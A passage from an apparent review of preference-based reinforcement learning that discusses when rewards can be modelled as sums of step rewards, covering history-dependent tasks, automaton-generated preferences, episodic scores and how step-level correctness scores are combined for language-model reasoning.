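Many of these rewards would be additive if the state contained a little more information. In the key task, one extra bit could record whether the agent has the key. For the peak-end rule, the state could store the highest step reward so far, and the reward at the last step could then be the average of that number and the step's original reward. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do double backflips using 300 human comparisons, while the agent with an additive reward failed to learn them. The additive model might have worked if the state had included a count of completed rotations, but they did not test this.

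*RLAF* (2025) summarises the history with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that change as events occur. It uses the automaton to generate preferences between trajectory segments for tasks whose rewards depend on the order of events. With 10 environment states and three automaton states, the learner has to distinguish only 30 combinations at each step instead of the full history, however long the episode. The paper reports that its method often outperforms other approaches to such tasks in grid and continuous environments. The preferences come from the automaton, so their dependence on history is assumed, and the experiments do not test whether people judge this way.

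Scores for whole episodes also do not show whether the reward is a sum of step rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) points out that a score given at the end of an episode can reflect rewards that depend on history. The same score could also come from a plain sum. Additive models remain in use for control tasks. For example, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds people's reasons to their comparisons but still scores a trajectory by its discounted sum of step rewards.

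For language models, whose state already contains the full text, the practical question is often how to combine scores for separate reasoning steps. Ren and Xie observe that work on mathematical reasoning effectively uses the all-success rule, since a solution is correct only if every step is. Suppose a reward model gives each step a probability of being correct and treats the steps as independent. A solution with three steps at 90% each then has a 73% chance of being correct, and one with ten steps at 95% each has a 60% chance. Adding the probabilities would instead favour the longer solution, 9.5 to 2.7.

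Adding the logarithms of the scores would rank the two solutions in the same order as multiplying the scores. A learner that only has to rank finished solutions can therefore use an additive model with log-transformed scores, as long as no score is exactly zero. The sum and the product can still rank policies with random outcomes differently, because averaging logarithms generally gives a different result from taking the logarithm of the average.

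Kim and colleagues' results do not show whether a larger state would close the gap in control tasks. Their LSTM, effectively an additive model with a learned memory, scored far below Preference Transformer in the mazes. But the policies in that experiment saw only the current state, so the LSTM's memory could affect the reward but was not available to the agent when it chose an action. A fairer test would give the policy the same memory and use the same network design for every reward model, once with equal weights and once with learned weights. Measuring both accuracy on new human comparisons and the quality of the resulting policies would then separate the effect of memory from the effect of using a rule other than a sum.
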